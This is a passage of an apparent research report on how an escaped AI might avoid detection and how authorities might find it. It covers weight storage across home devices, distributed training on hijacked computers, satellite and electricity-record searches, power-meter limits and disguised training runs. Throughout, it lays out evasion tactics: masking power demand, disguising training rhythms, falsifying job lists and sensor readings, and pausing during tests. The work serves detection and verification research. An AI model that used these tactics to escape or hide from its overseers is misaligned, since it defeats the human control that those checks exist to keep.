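Copying a large model from house to house is also slow. Nolan writes that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, that is 2,500 GB, which would take more than 11 days to upload from one home at 2.5 megabytes per second. A model with public weights can avoid this delay because each new machine can download them from a public website. Some agents in Palisade's experiments did this without being told to. A stolen frontier model would first need somewhere to host its weights for download.

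### Training over the internet

When many machines train a model together, each usually works on different text, and they combine their proposed changes to the weights before the next step. For a model with 8.6 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per change, each machine would have to send about 17 GB per step. Uploading that from a home would take nearly two hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

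Researchers get around this by letting each machine train alone for many steps and then compressing the changes it sends. If compression shrinks the 17 GB a hundredfold and the machines exchange changes every half hour, each upload takes about 70 seconds and wastes only 4% of the time.

However, each machine then has to hold the whole model, plus working data several times larger than the weights. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a way to reduce the memory each machine needs, and reports using it to train a model with 2 billion parameters on 16 separate GPUs over the internet. Each GPU had 48 GB of memory, three times as much as the gaming card above.

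The largest published model trained over ordinary internet connections has 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that the volunteers who trained it could join without approval, and that it performs about as well as data-centre models of similar scale, although the comparison isn't fully controlled. An earlier internet-trained model, INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. By the common rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B on a similar amount of text would have taken about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.4% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

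An escaped AI with only home computers would face conditions closer to those in *Agora* (2026), in which 330 volunteers, most with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Each volunteer held only one part of the model, and volunteers joined and left throughout. The run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which 19 H100s could have completed in the same 40 days, so each H100 would have replaced about 17 volunteers. Weaker chips and time offline also contribute to that gap, so slow connections explain only part of it.

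At the same rate, 330 contributors would need more than 400 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. To finish in a year, an AI would need about 140,000 contributors. At 400 W each, they would draw 56 MW, compared with 8 to 11 MW for H100s for the same run. Taking over that many computers is conceivable. Guan and colleagues note that the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, though most of them presumably had no powerful GPU.

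A frontier model would also be far larger than 8.6 billion parameters, so the AI would have to divide it into many more parts and send more data between them. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of training on scattered devices, finds that most existing systems address a single concern, such as distributing the training or splitting up the model. An AI training in secret on hijacked computers would have to handle all of these problems at once, even as owners turned their machines off at night. It seems that an AI could not yet use this method to train a successor that could compete with the leading developers' models.

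### What a dispersed AI could do

An AI spread across small devices would be best at work that isn't urgent and can be divided into separate jobs, such as writing fraudulent messages. A gaming computer could run a small model for this without exchanging much data with other computers, and losing one machine would interrupt only the conversations it was handling.

The time needed for longer tasks depends heavily on the device. Suppose that breaking into a company's network takes an agent 200 steps of 500 tokens each. Anthropic's 15 TV boxes would need about three days just to write those 100,000 tokens, plus more time to read the results of each step. The gaming computer could write them in 12 minutes, so its limit would be the skill of a model small enough to fit on it. Premise 3 is therefore already weak for small machines if the harm needs only a modest model, and it will weaken further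 as small models improve.

A dispersed AI couldn't run a frontier model at a useful speed on household gadgets, but it could use them to store one. If each device had 5 GB of free disk space, 500 devices could hold one copy of a 2,500 GB model, and 5,000 could hold ten. An AI that had lost its data-centre chips could leave its weights on these devices while a smaller model, running on a few gaming computers, looked for another server to rent or break into.

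## Finding an unknown computing site from outside

If a hidden site's chips and electricity are paid for, no theft victim or unpaid supplier will raise the alarm. Premise 4 assumes that outsiders would notice the site anyway. To do so, they would have to pick out a building they had no particular reason to suspect and realise what was running inside.

### What satellite images show

Analysts searching satellite images for data centres look mainly for cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that modern AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, where it looks from above like rectangular boxes with fans on top. Rows of diesel backup generators and a nearby substation help distinguish the building from a warehouse or factory.

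Counting and measuring the fans also gives a rough estimate of how much power the site can use, because nearly all of that power ends up as heat. On one building at a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site gave almost exactly the same figure.

Finding the right building in the first place is harder. Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a company announcement or a permit. When the New York Times mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, the researchers looked at images of one county, spotted a large area of newly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They already knew the company and the county, but someone looking for an escaped AI might know neither. Company names in public records may not help. Cleanview's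 *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* says that even lawful developers use obscure holding companies for as long as they can, and that Meta used one called Wildcat LLC.

Infrared cameras record heat. DataCentreNews UK describes a thermal satellite image, at 3.5 metres per pixel, of a huge cryptocurrency mine in Texas. SatVu, which released the image, says it shows which parts of the site are running and which are dormant.

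A small site is much less conspicuous. A building of about 2,000 square metres can hold 10 MW of H100s, and would then give off 5 kW of heat per square metre, about five times as much as midday summer sunlight delivers. With only 0.5 MW of hardware, the same building would give off 250 watts per square metre, a quarter of midday sunlight. Its heat would be easier to detect at night, but so would the heat from other businesses, such as bakeries and laundries.

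Power lines are another clue to a very large site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that even public satellite images show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as a very large data centre. According to the paper, it is unlikely that any large data centre currently runs on buried transmission lines. But a 0.5 MW site could use its building's existing power cable.

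Some large sites also lack the usual signs. Epoch AI says a standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether someone could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. Thermal detection would probably work only in very shallow or calm water, but satellites would have a good chance of spotting the construction. An ordinary industrial building would be a much easier hiding place, according to the paper, because equipment can arrive in normal deliveries and people going in and out don't attract attention.

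### Electricity bills, invoices and informants

A busy computing site draws nearly as much power at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m., while most offices and shops use far less at night. A utility can search its billing records for customers with high, flat demand. The results would also include cold stores, telephone exchanges, paper mills and legal cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of about 10 GW.

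An AI could make its power demand look less unusual. If it halved its power use for 12 hours every night, its demand would resemble that of a business with a day shift, but it would lose about a quarter of its computing. If it generated its own power off the grid, the utility would have no record of its consumption.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' sales records could also reveal a hidden site. However, a sales record identifies the buyer, who may have installed the equipment elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the AI chips sold through 2025 would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s would draw about 1 GW, so the limit excludes only very large clusters.

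*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective against governments that might cheat on a treaty. The staff of a secret government project would generally know that their work was secret. People who help an escaped AI, however, may believe they work for an ordinary start-up and so have nothing to report. A small site also employs fewer people who might talk.

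Internet traffic reveals little about such a site. If a 0.5 MW site ran 12,000 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, each writing 30 tokens per second at about 4 bytes per token, it would send 1.4 megabytes per second, about as much data as two or three households streaming video. The web pages the copies read would add more, but many ordinary businesses have connections that could handle the traffic. Sensors can detect the noise and vibration of fans and compressors, but only from nearby, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspected site rather than to search for one.

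### How detection weakens as sites shrink

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, examines how small a computing site must be for detection methods to stop working. It assumes that governments have agreed to limit AI and must supervise every chip that could be used to break the agreement. They must make sure that supervised chips are used within the rules, stop new chips from going anywhere unsupervised, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Of the eight proposals the paper reviews, six would use satellites to find undeclared chips and five would use electricity records. None assesses whether these methods would still work on much smaller sites.

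The table gives the study's findings for sites of three sizes whose owners make no special effort to hide them.

| Site | Cooling equipment | Electricity customers with similar demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW (10,000 H100s) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, rare on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, chemical plants and large hospital campuses |
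| 1 MW (1,000 H100s) | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 data centres, plus large hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
| 0.1 MW (100 H100s) | Ordinary air-conditioning units, as on 43% of American commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of medium-sized businesses |

The data centre counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which probably missed some company-owned and Chinese sites. The range is so wide because Pilz and Heim gave no figure for 1 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten could say only that it lies between the counts for larger and smaller sites.

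The equipment at a 10 MW site looks out of place because the site needs only about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1 MW, the equipment is common on other buildings, and at 0.1 MW the whole site fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures still show only the outside of the building, and the flights need permission.

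A test of automated detection supports the 10 MW dividing line. Joshua Clymer built a program that distinguishes data centres from other buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four is a small sample, since a program that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

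Concealment could defeat the detection methods for larger sites too. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They add that this range is very uncertain because researchers have hardly studied concealment.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the amount of computing needed to do harm falls, hidden sites will become impossible to find before chips become impossible to track. Every method of finding a site depends on something that shrinks with it, such as the cooling equipment, the power demand or the number of staff. Chip tracking follows each chip from the factory to a supervised building, so it works the same way whether the buyer wants 100 chips or 100,000. Small quantities are easier to steal in transit, but there is no quantity below which tracking fails. If tracking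 worked perfectly, governments would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began.

The argument is convincing about the direction of change, but it compares detection as it works today with a tracking system that nobody has built. Existing controls on chips have failed to stop the smuggling of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China. Any chips that disappeared before tracking began would still have to be found by searching. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless reached a similar view in 2024, preferring chip tracking to hunting for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips and partly because several small sites can work together as one large one.

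The agreement would also make searching easier. If every large AI site had to be on an official list, an unlisted one would be suspicious as soon as somebody found it. Without a list, a 10 MW data centre would be one of several hundred or more, nearly all of them legitimate, so satellites might easily find an escaped AI's building without anyone realising what it was.

### The share of AI chips that researchers have located

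Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has since found many more sites. On 3 December 2026 it estimated its coverage at 46% of the AI computing capacity in operation, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

Both figures are minimums for what a determined search could achieve. Epoch AI works mostly from public sources, concentrates on the United States and generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024. It also prioritises large sites. The 99 it covers average about 200 MW, and it says the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. A government could do much better with the same number of staff if it could demand utility records and customs declarations, or send inspectors inside.

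But Epoch AI's success is weak evidence that outsiders could find a site someone is trying to hide. Most of its searches start with information that owners, officials or journalists have published, and the owner of a secret site would try to keep such information private. Finding a site also doesn't always reveal who is using it. Epoch AI says that arrangements between AI companies and the owners of particular data centres are often secret.

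### False alarms

Suppose that a country has 20,000 buildings that look much like a 1 MW computing site, and that one of them houses an escaped AI. Investigators have a test that flags 99% of hidden sites. Its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent buildings that it wrongly flags, is 1%. The test will almost certainly flag the right building, but it will also flag

19,999 × 0.01 ≈ 200 innocent ones.

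The chance that a flagged building is the right one is therefore 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 200), or about 0.5%. This depends heavily on how many similar buildings there are and how often the test is wrong.

| Similar buildings | False-alarm rate | Innocent buildings flagged | Chance that a flagged building is the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 0.5% |
| 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 0.05% |
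| 2,000,000 | 1% | 20,000 | 0.005% |

Two hundred false alarms would be manageable. If each team of inspectors could visit one building a day, ten teams would finish in four weeks. The false alarms in the last row, which is closer to the situation at 0.1 MW, would take the same ten teams more than five years, and the AI could have moved by then.

A second test with the same accuracy would reduce the 200 innocent buildings to two if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with electricity records for this reason and describe them as independent. They are independent in the sense that disguising a building doesn't change its electricity bill, but their false alarms may still overlap. Cold stores have big cooling units and run day and night, so both tests could easily flag them, and the second would then remove far fewer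 than 99% of the false alarms.

No one has demonstrated a test this accurate for 1 MW sites. Clymer's program missed all four small sites in its sample, including the 1.2 MW one. Investigators with a tip about a town or a front company could start with 50 buildings instead of 20,000.

### Illegal cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency miners earn digital coins by running specialised computers around the clock. Many hide their machines because they steal electricity or lack a licence, so searches for them test whether authorities can find secret computing sites. A typical mining machine draws about 3 kW, more than an H100 GPU under heavy load.

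Malaysia's national utility found 13,827 illegal bitcoin mining premises between 2020 and August 2025 and lost 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion) to their electricity theft, according to The Star's *Electricity theft from illegal bitcoin mining costs TNB RM4.57bil in losses* (2025). At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the lost money would pay for an average draw of about 220 MW over the whole period.

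To find Bitcoin miners who steal electricity, Malaysian police fly heat-sensing drones over shops and abandoned houses and carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use, according to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025). Some neighbours complained of strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings that miners played to cover the sound of their machines. Miners also install heat shields and move from one empty building to another. Eng's *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* reports that the utility keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants.

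These mines are far smaller than the sites that satellites can reliably identify. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026 yielded 75,578 machines. That is about 25 machines per raid, or 75 kW, less than a hundredth of the 10 MW threshold. Investigators can therefore find sites well below 1 MW if they have local records, people on the ground and complaints from neighbours.

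It is less clear how long the mines lasted. Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that 71 machines ran in four rented premises in the state of Johor for about a month before police raided them in July 2026. A longer-running mine opened in a half-empty shopping mall in early 2022. Its operators had left by early 2025, after a TikTok video of their machines went viral, though it isn't clear whether they were stealing power.

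The utility lost about $80,000 for each of the 13,827 premises, which allows a crude estimate of how long the average mine ran. If a typical mine drew 75 kW, it used about $66,000 worth of electricity a year, so it ran for a little over a year. A raid can cover several premises, as in Johor, in which case each one drew less power and the average mine ran longer.

Data from Iran give a rare indication of how many illegal mines the authorities miss. National electricity demand fell by 2,400 MW during an internet outage linked to the conflict with Israel. Iran International reports that the state power company attributed the drop to more than 900,000 illegal mining machines going offline. The authorities had seized just over 250,000 machines by then, according to DigitalMoneyBox's *Crypto Mining Blamed for Up to 20% of Iran's Power Imbalance*. If both numbers are right, they had found little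 more than a fifth of the combined total.

The true share may be higher, because an internet outage in wartime also closes offices and factories. ForkLog's *Nearly 400,000 Illegal ASIC Miners Discovered in Iran* cites another official's estimate of 427,000 machines, over 95% of them unlicensed. By that estimate, the authorities had found nearly 40%. By either estimate, hundreds of thousands of machines, together drawing well over 1,000 MW, were still running after years of searching.

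Iran has searched hard for illegal miners. It used spies to look for them in homes and mosques, Fortune (2021) reported, and the power company now pays up to about $2,300 for a tip. Investigators treat high electricity use and surveillance cameras as warning signs. In January 2021 the authorities closed 1,620 illegal operations that had reportedly used a combined 250 MW over 18 months, according to Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000*. That is an average of about 150 kW each. The head of a licensed mining company told Naharnet (2024) that some miners have responded by spreading their machines over several apartments. Police are still finding machines, and Odoğlu's *İran polisi* (2026) reports that they seized 7,556 in recent operations.

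A bitcoin mine in Thailand was discovered because it overloaded the local grid. The Block's *Thailand busts bitcoin mine after repeated power outages* describes a raid on a house in Ratchaburi province after neighbours suffered repeated power cuts. The cuts had begun around mid-July, probably when the mine reached full operation. Its operator had paid very little for the electricity it used.

Electricity theft is the main reason these cases may not apply to an escaped AI. When miners bypass a meter, the utility delivers more power to a street than it bills for, and it can narrow down where the difference goes. An AI that paid its bills would leave no such gap. It could also afford a proper connection and sound insulation, which would cost little compared with the $12.5 million of chips in a 0.5 MW site. Miners have thin profits and use cheap buildings, so they are more likely to overload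 a transformer or annoy the neighbours.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on the number of mines. If 2,000 of the 20,000 buildings in the earlier example were illegal mines, the same test would flag 1,980 of them and 180 of the others, so more than nine flags in ten would be correct. Malaysia's investigators can find something worthwhile on many of their visits, but people searching for a single AI site would be wrong nearly every time and might give up or grow careless.

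But governments would surely try harder to find an escaped AI than to recover unpaid electricity bills, if they knew it existed. They could search several kinds of records at once and offer much larger rewards. Iran and Malaysia rely heavily on ordinary police and utility staff for their searches, and still find sites of around 100 kW.

Recognising a building used by an escaped AI would be harder than finding it. Police who break into a Malaysian shop and find 25 cryptocurrency mining machines wired to bypass the meter know at once that they have found a crime. Inspectors who visited an escaped AI's building might find ordinary servers, a valid lease and an electricity bill paid on time. Unless they could tell what the chips were computing, they would probably rule the building out.

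## What a power meter reveals about a known site

An AI that hijacks a data centre, or runs without permission on its developer's servers, is in a building that people already know about. Premise 4 then depends on whether anyone can tell that some of the work there is unauthorised. The site keeps records that could show this, such as job lists, bills and chip sensor readings, but an AI that controlled the site's software could falsify them all.

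Power metering means measuring a site's electricity draw with an instrument that the site's own computers cannot alter. Researchers have proposed it for checking that companies and governments respect limits on AI. Every calculation uses energy, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that even a trustworthy meter is, on its own, a weak check on how much computing a site has done.

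### Why energy per operation varies

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch uses a little energy. Its power draw is roughly

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

The overhead is what the chip draws whether or not it is computing. If the overhead and the energy per operation were both constant, an inspector could work out the number of operations from the meter reading. But the energy per operation depends on the work. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues compared the most and least expensive cases for each of several factors:

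- The number format changes the cost up to 13.5-fold, because arithmetic on long, precise numbers uses more circuitry than arithmetic on short ones.
- The values in the data change it 1.88-fold, because some values make more transistors switch than others.
- The place where the chip keeps the data changes it only 1.04-fold. The test program did a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetched, and other programs would probably show a larger effect.
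- The voltage changes it about 1.5-fold. This figure is an estimate, because the computing platform didn't let the researchers fix the chip's clock speed. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so a variation of 10% either way gives (1.1 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 1.5.

Measured energy use ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, so one joule could power from about 51 billion to 1.3 trillion operations. The chip's idle power also varied, from 63 to 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing.

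### The energy limit and the capacity limit

Suppose an operator declares what a machine did over some period, and an inspector checks the declaration against the power meter. Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest hidden computation that the power trace cannot exclude, as a fraction of the most the machine could compute in that period in the declared number format. A β of 0 means the meter rules out any hidden work, while a β of 1 means hidden work equal to the machine's full capacity could go unnoticed. The definition assumes that the meter is accurate and that the inspector has confirmed by other means that the declared work really ran.

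Two limits determine β. One is energy. Declared work in a common 16-bit format cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation on the A100. The inspector has to accept a reading at the top of this range, because an honest run might produce it. If the work actually cost the minimum, 1.09 picojoules per declared operation are left over. The cheapest hidden operation the researchers measured cost 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation can provide cover for about 2.1 hidden ones. Uncertainty about the overhead leaves room for a further 0.26 of the machine's capacity. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of the capacity, then

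energy limit = 2.14*h* + 0.26.

The other limit is capacity, because hidden work also needs time on the machine. The declared work leaves a share 1 − *h* of the time free. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs *γ* times as fast as the declared one, then

capacity limit = (1 − *h*) × *γ*.

In the paper's example, the machine could do 12 units of work over the whole period in the declared format. The declared jobs take half the period and do 6 units. In the other half, the machine can do 12 hidden units by using a format that is twice as fast, which equals its full-period capacity in the declared format.

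β is the smaller of the two limits. The table applies both formulas to the A100, with hidden work that runs twice as fast as the declared work.

| Share of capacity in declared use | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

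An escaped AI would struggle to hide its work on an idle machine, because almost any extra electricity use looks suspicious. Extra use is easy to hide on a fully occupied machine, but that machine has no time left to run the AI's work. The worst case for the inspector is 1.16, when the machine is a little under half full.

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound, since it assumes that every unknown has the value that most helps the cheat. It falls to 0.91 when calculated with the speeds that the researchers' own programs reached instead of the chip's published maximum speeds. The researchers also tried to hide work from the meter on a real chip. In their most successful attempt, the chip did 0.41 of a machine's worth of hidden work while its total energy use stayed within the range of an honest run. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

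### What else the inspector needs to know

More information brings β down a long way. Each row of this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the inspector can establish or assume | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The declared work used the declared number format | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work needs, from running it again on trusted hardware | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those of a real language model | 0.071 |
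| The chip's overhead was that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The second row applies only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed during the original run, because the energy used depends on the chip's voltage, which varies with clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of establishing that speed is ready for use. Without one, rerunning the work hardly helps, and β stays at about 1.

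The third row is an assumption about the hidden work that fits an escaped AI fairly well. The operations that use the least energy on the chip multiply zeros, which achieves nothing. When the researchers ran part of a real language model, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, five times as much. An AI running copies of itself would be doing much the same kind of work, but the researchers tested only two configurations and don't claim that all useful computation uses this much energy.

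Even if the fraction were only 0.059 at a site with 10,000 chips, the hidden work could equal that of 590 chips, which is more than the 0.5 MW site in the earlier examples would hold. Those 590 chips would fill more than 70 eight-chip servers. One such server is enough to run a copy of many models and makes up only 0.08% of the site's chips.

Nobody has shown that the figure applies to 10,000 chips. The study used one model of chip and has no formula for a whole facility, where an operator could divide the declared work among chips in many ways. The researchers also read energy use from a counter on the chip in place of an external meter. A meter on the site's supply would include the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which would make β larger.

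Combining power with other measurements gives better estimates, at least when the inspector knows what kind of work to expect. A forum post, *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, describes a way to estimate the size of a language-model training run from power draw, memory use and the traffic between chips. The median error was 10.4% on undisguised runs and about 25% on runs that used the most effective disguise. In the worst case, the estimate missed 41% of the computation.

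### The rhythm of a training run

The timing of power use can reveal what kind of work is running, even when the total is a poor guide to how much. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate in step, then pause together to exchange results, and their power draw falls sharply during each pause. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs whose power draw might swing between 35 MW and 7 MW.

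Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm, which they put at roughly one cycle per second. They simulated five-minute power traces from a data centre. A large training run dominated the load in half of the traces, and inference dominated it in the other half. Smaller background training jobs made up a tenth of the load in both halves.

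The rhythm of a real training run drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip. The researchers therefore used a sonar method that cuts the power trace into short overlapping pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong frequency that persists while changing slowly. It detected at least 96% of the training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 59% of runs with slight drift.

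The meter has to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection fell to 33%. Utility records are far too coarse for this, since utilities typically compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*).

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period would produce about three alarms a day at an honest site, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore accumulate evidence across periods and raise an alarm only when the combined evidence is strong. In a simulated day, three of 2,000 honest sites (0.15%) set off an alarm, close to the method's target of 0.1%.

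### What hiding a training run costs

Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways of disguising a training run, at 46 settings. At 43 of those settings, the detector still caught at least 95% of five-minute periods. The best disguise they found, a variant they tried afterwards, hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector caught 44% of the runs that used it within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

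The other 13% went undetected for the day, and some might never be detected. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence didn't build up on average, so watching for longer wouldn't have helped.

The two most effective disguises also made training less efficient. In tests on a model with only 30 million parameters, the better disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality as an undisguised run, and the other needed 267% more. On the earlier estimate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The better disguise would stretch that to 193 days, or require about 56,000 chips to finish in 100. An AI using somebody else's hardware would also have to avoid every other kind of discovery throughout the run. The researchers don't know whether a frontier model would need as much extra computation.

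Two other studies took readings from real chips at much closer range. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings per second. Five seconds of data were enough to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors built into nine types of Nvidia chip, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities once a second.

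| Study | Source of the readings | Result on ordinary work | Result on the best-disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole site | At least 96% of training detected | 27% of five-minute periods, 87% of runs within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the cables of one chip | 97% of work classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
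| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors built into the chips | 98.2% of work classified correctly | 43–87% classified correctly |

The percentages in the table measure slightly different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But they consistently show that ordinary training is easy to recognise and that some disguises work part of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp also found that their four disguises slowed training on real hardware by 28% to 69%.

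### How far to trust the simulation

The results for a whole site are the most relevant to an inspector, but unlike the other results, they rest on simulated data. The simulated training runs follow a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), in which the chips spend 55% to 80% of each cycle calculating. That model draws on published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and haven't checked it against a real data centre. If real inference looks more like training than they assumed, there will be more false alarms.

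Evidence from real sites supports the idea that the rhythm exists but suggests that its speed varies more than the simulation allows. Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, report that the drops in power can occur about once a second or only once every few tens of seconds, depending on job size. In a trace that Jensen and colleagues used to test their equipment, the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart. The detector searched only for cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. An inspector could extend the search to slower rhythms, but would have to analyse longer stretches of data.

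Data centres are also starting to remove the signal, because large, regular swings in power use can damage generators and other grid equipment. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype, with a battery for each rack, that turns a sudden drop into a gradual change over 30 seconds or more. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes smoothing software that the company has adopted in its cloud business. At a site that uses systems like these, a steady load would be no evidence against training. If the site uses batteries, an inspector could recover the rhythm by placing the meter between the batteries and the chips.

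Detection methods can also mistake other work for training. Kimpson and colleagues tested their methods on five simulated loads that weren't training but had a similar rhythm, including a program unrelated to AI and a stream of inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Every method classified all five as training at least 97% of the time. An alarm therefore doesn't prove that anyone is training a model, but it is a reason to check what jobs the machines are running.

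### A dishonest operator and a hijacked one

In both their papers, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator is the one hiding something. That assumption fits a company that breaks an agreement, but not a data centre that an escaped AI has hijacked, where the operator is a victim and would normally want to help.

A cooperative operator can truthfully tell an inspector which jobs it meant to run, run them again for comparison, and let engineers attach meters to individual racks. A dishonest operator would withhold much of this help. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that probes like theirs need physical access to the hardware, and probably continuous monitoring on site. An operator whose machines had been hijacked might pay for that monitoring, which a dishonest operator would resist.

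A meter on the supply of a 10 MW site that is accurate to 1% can be wrong by 100 kW, about the draw of 12 busy H100 servers. Meters on individual racks would help a great deal, because one server at full power is easy to spot on a single rack if it should be idle according to the operator's records.

The operator could also briefly stop all its known jobs and check whether the power draw falls to the idle level. At the earlier price of $2.40 per chip per hour, pausing 10,000 chips for an hour would cost about $24,000 and annoy customers. An AI that knew about the test could pause as well, so it would be better for the operator to arrange the test without using the site's computers.

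However, the operator may be honestly wrong about what its machines are doing, because it relies on software to tell. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud customer, who controls only the programs on a rented machine, from a hardware operator, who controls all the software on it. An escaped AI could be in either position. If it had stolen one customer's account, the cloud company's readings from the chips would still be reliable, but if it had taken over the system that manages the whole site, it could change both the job list and the sensor readings to match. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that whoever controls a chip's software can forge its readings or replay old ones, and Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if nobody can do that.

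The main argument for an independent power meter at a site with an honest operator is that an AI can rewrite the site's logs remotely but would need a person's help to move the meter's clamp on a power cable. The meter would have to store and send its data without using the site's computers, or its readings would be as easy to forge as the logs.

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work really ran. If an AI cancelled a long experiment, used the chips for itself and reported that the experiment was still running, the meter might show a normal total power draw. Somebody would have to check the experiment's results to find out.

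The training detector is also of limited use where training is normal. At an AI developer's own site, it would regularly detect authorised runs, and the developer would have to work out whether any run was unauthorised. If an AI had rented the chips under a false name, its training run would look like any other customer's, and the meter couldn't show who the customer was.

### Why stolen inference is harder to see than training

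An escaped AI would spend most of its computing time on inference, which draws power in no regular pattern that a meter could detect, because the mix of requests on each server changes at every step as some finish and others join. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes the power swings that training causes across a facility and states that "AI inference does not create similar electrical patterns".

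The difference grows with the size of the site. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each. If all the servers work on one training run, their power draw rises and falls together, and the total swing is 1,250 times that of one server. If each server handles separate requests, most of the ups and downs cancel out. Kimpson and colleagues note that such random variations grow only with the square root of the number of independent systems, so the total swing would be about √1,250 ≈ 35 times that of one server.

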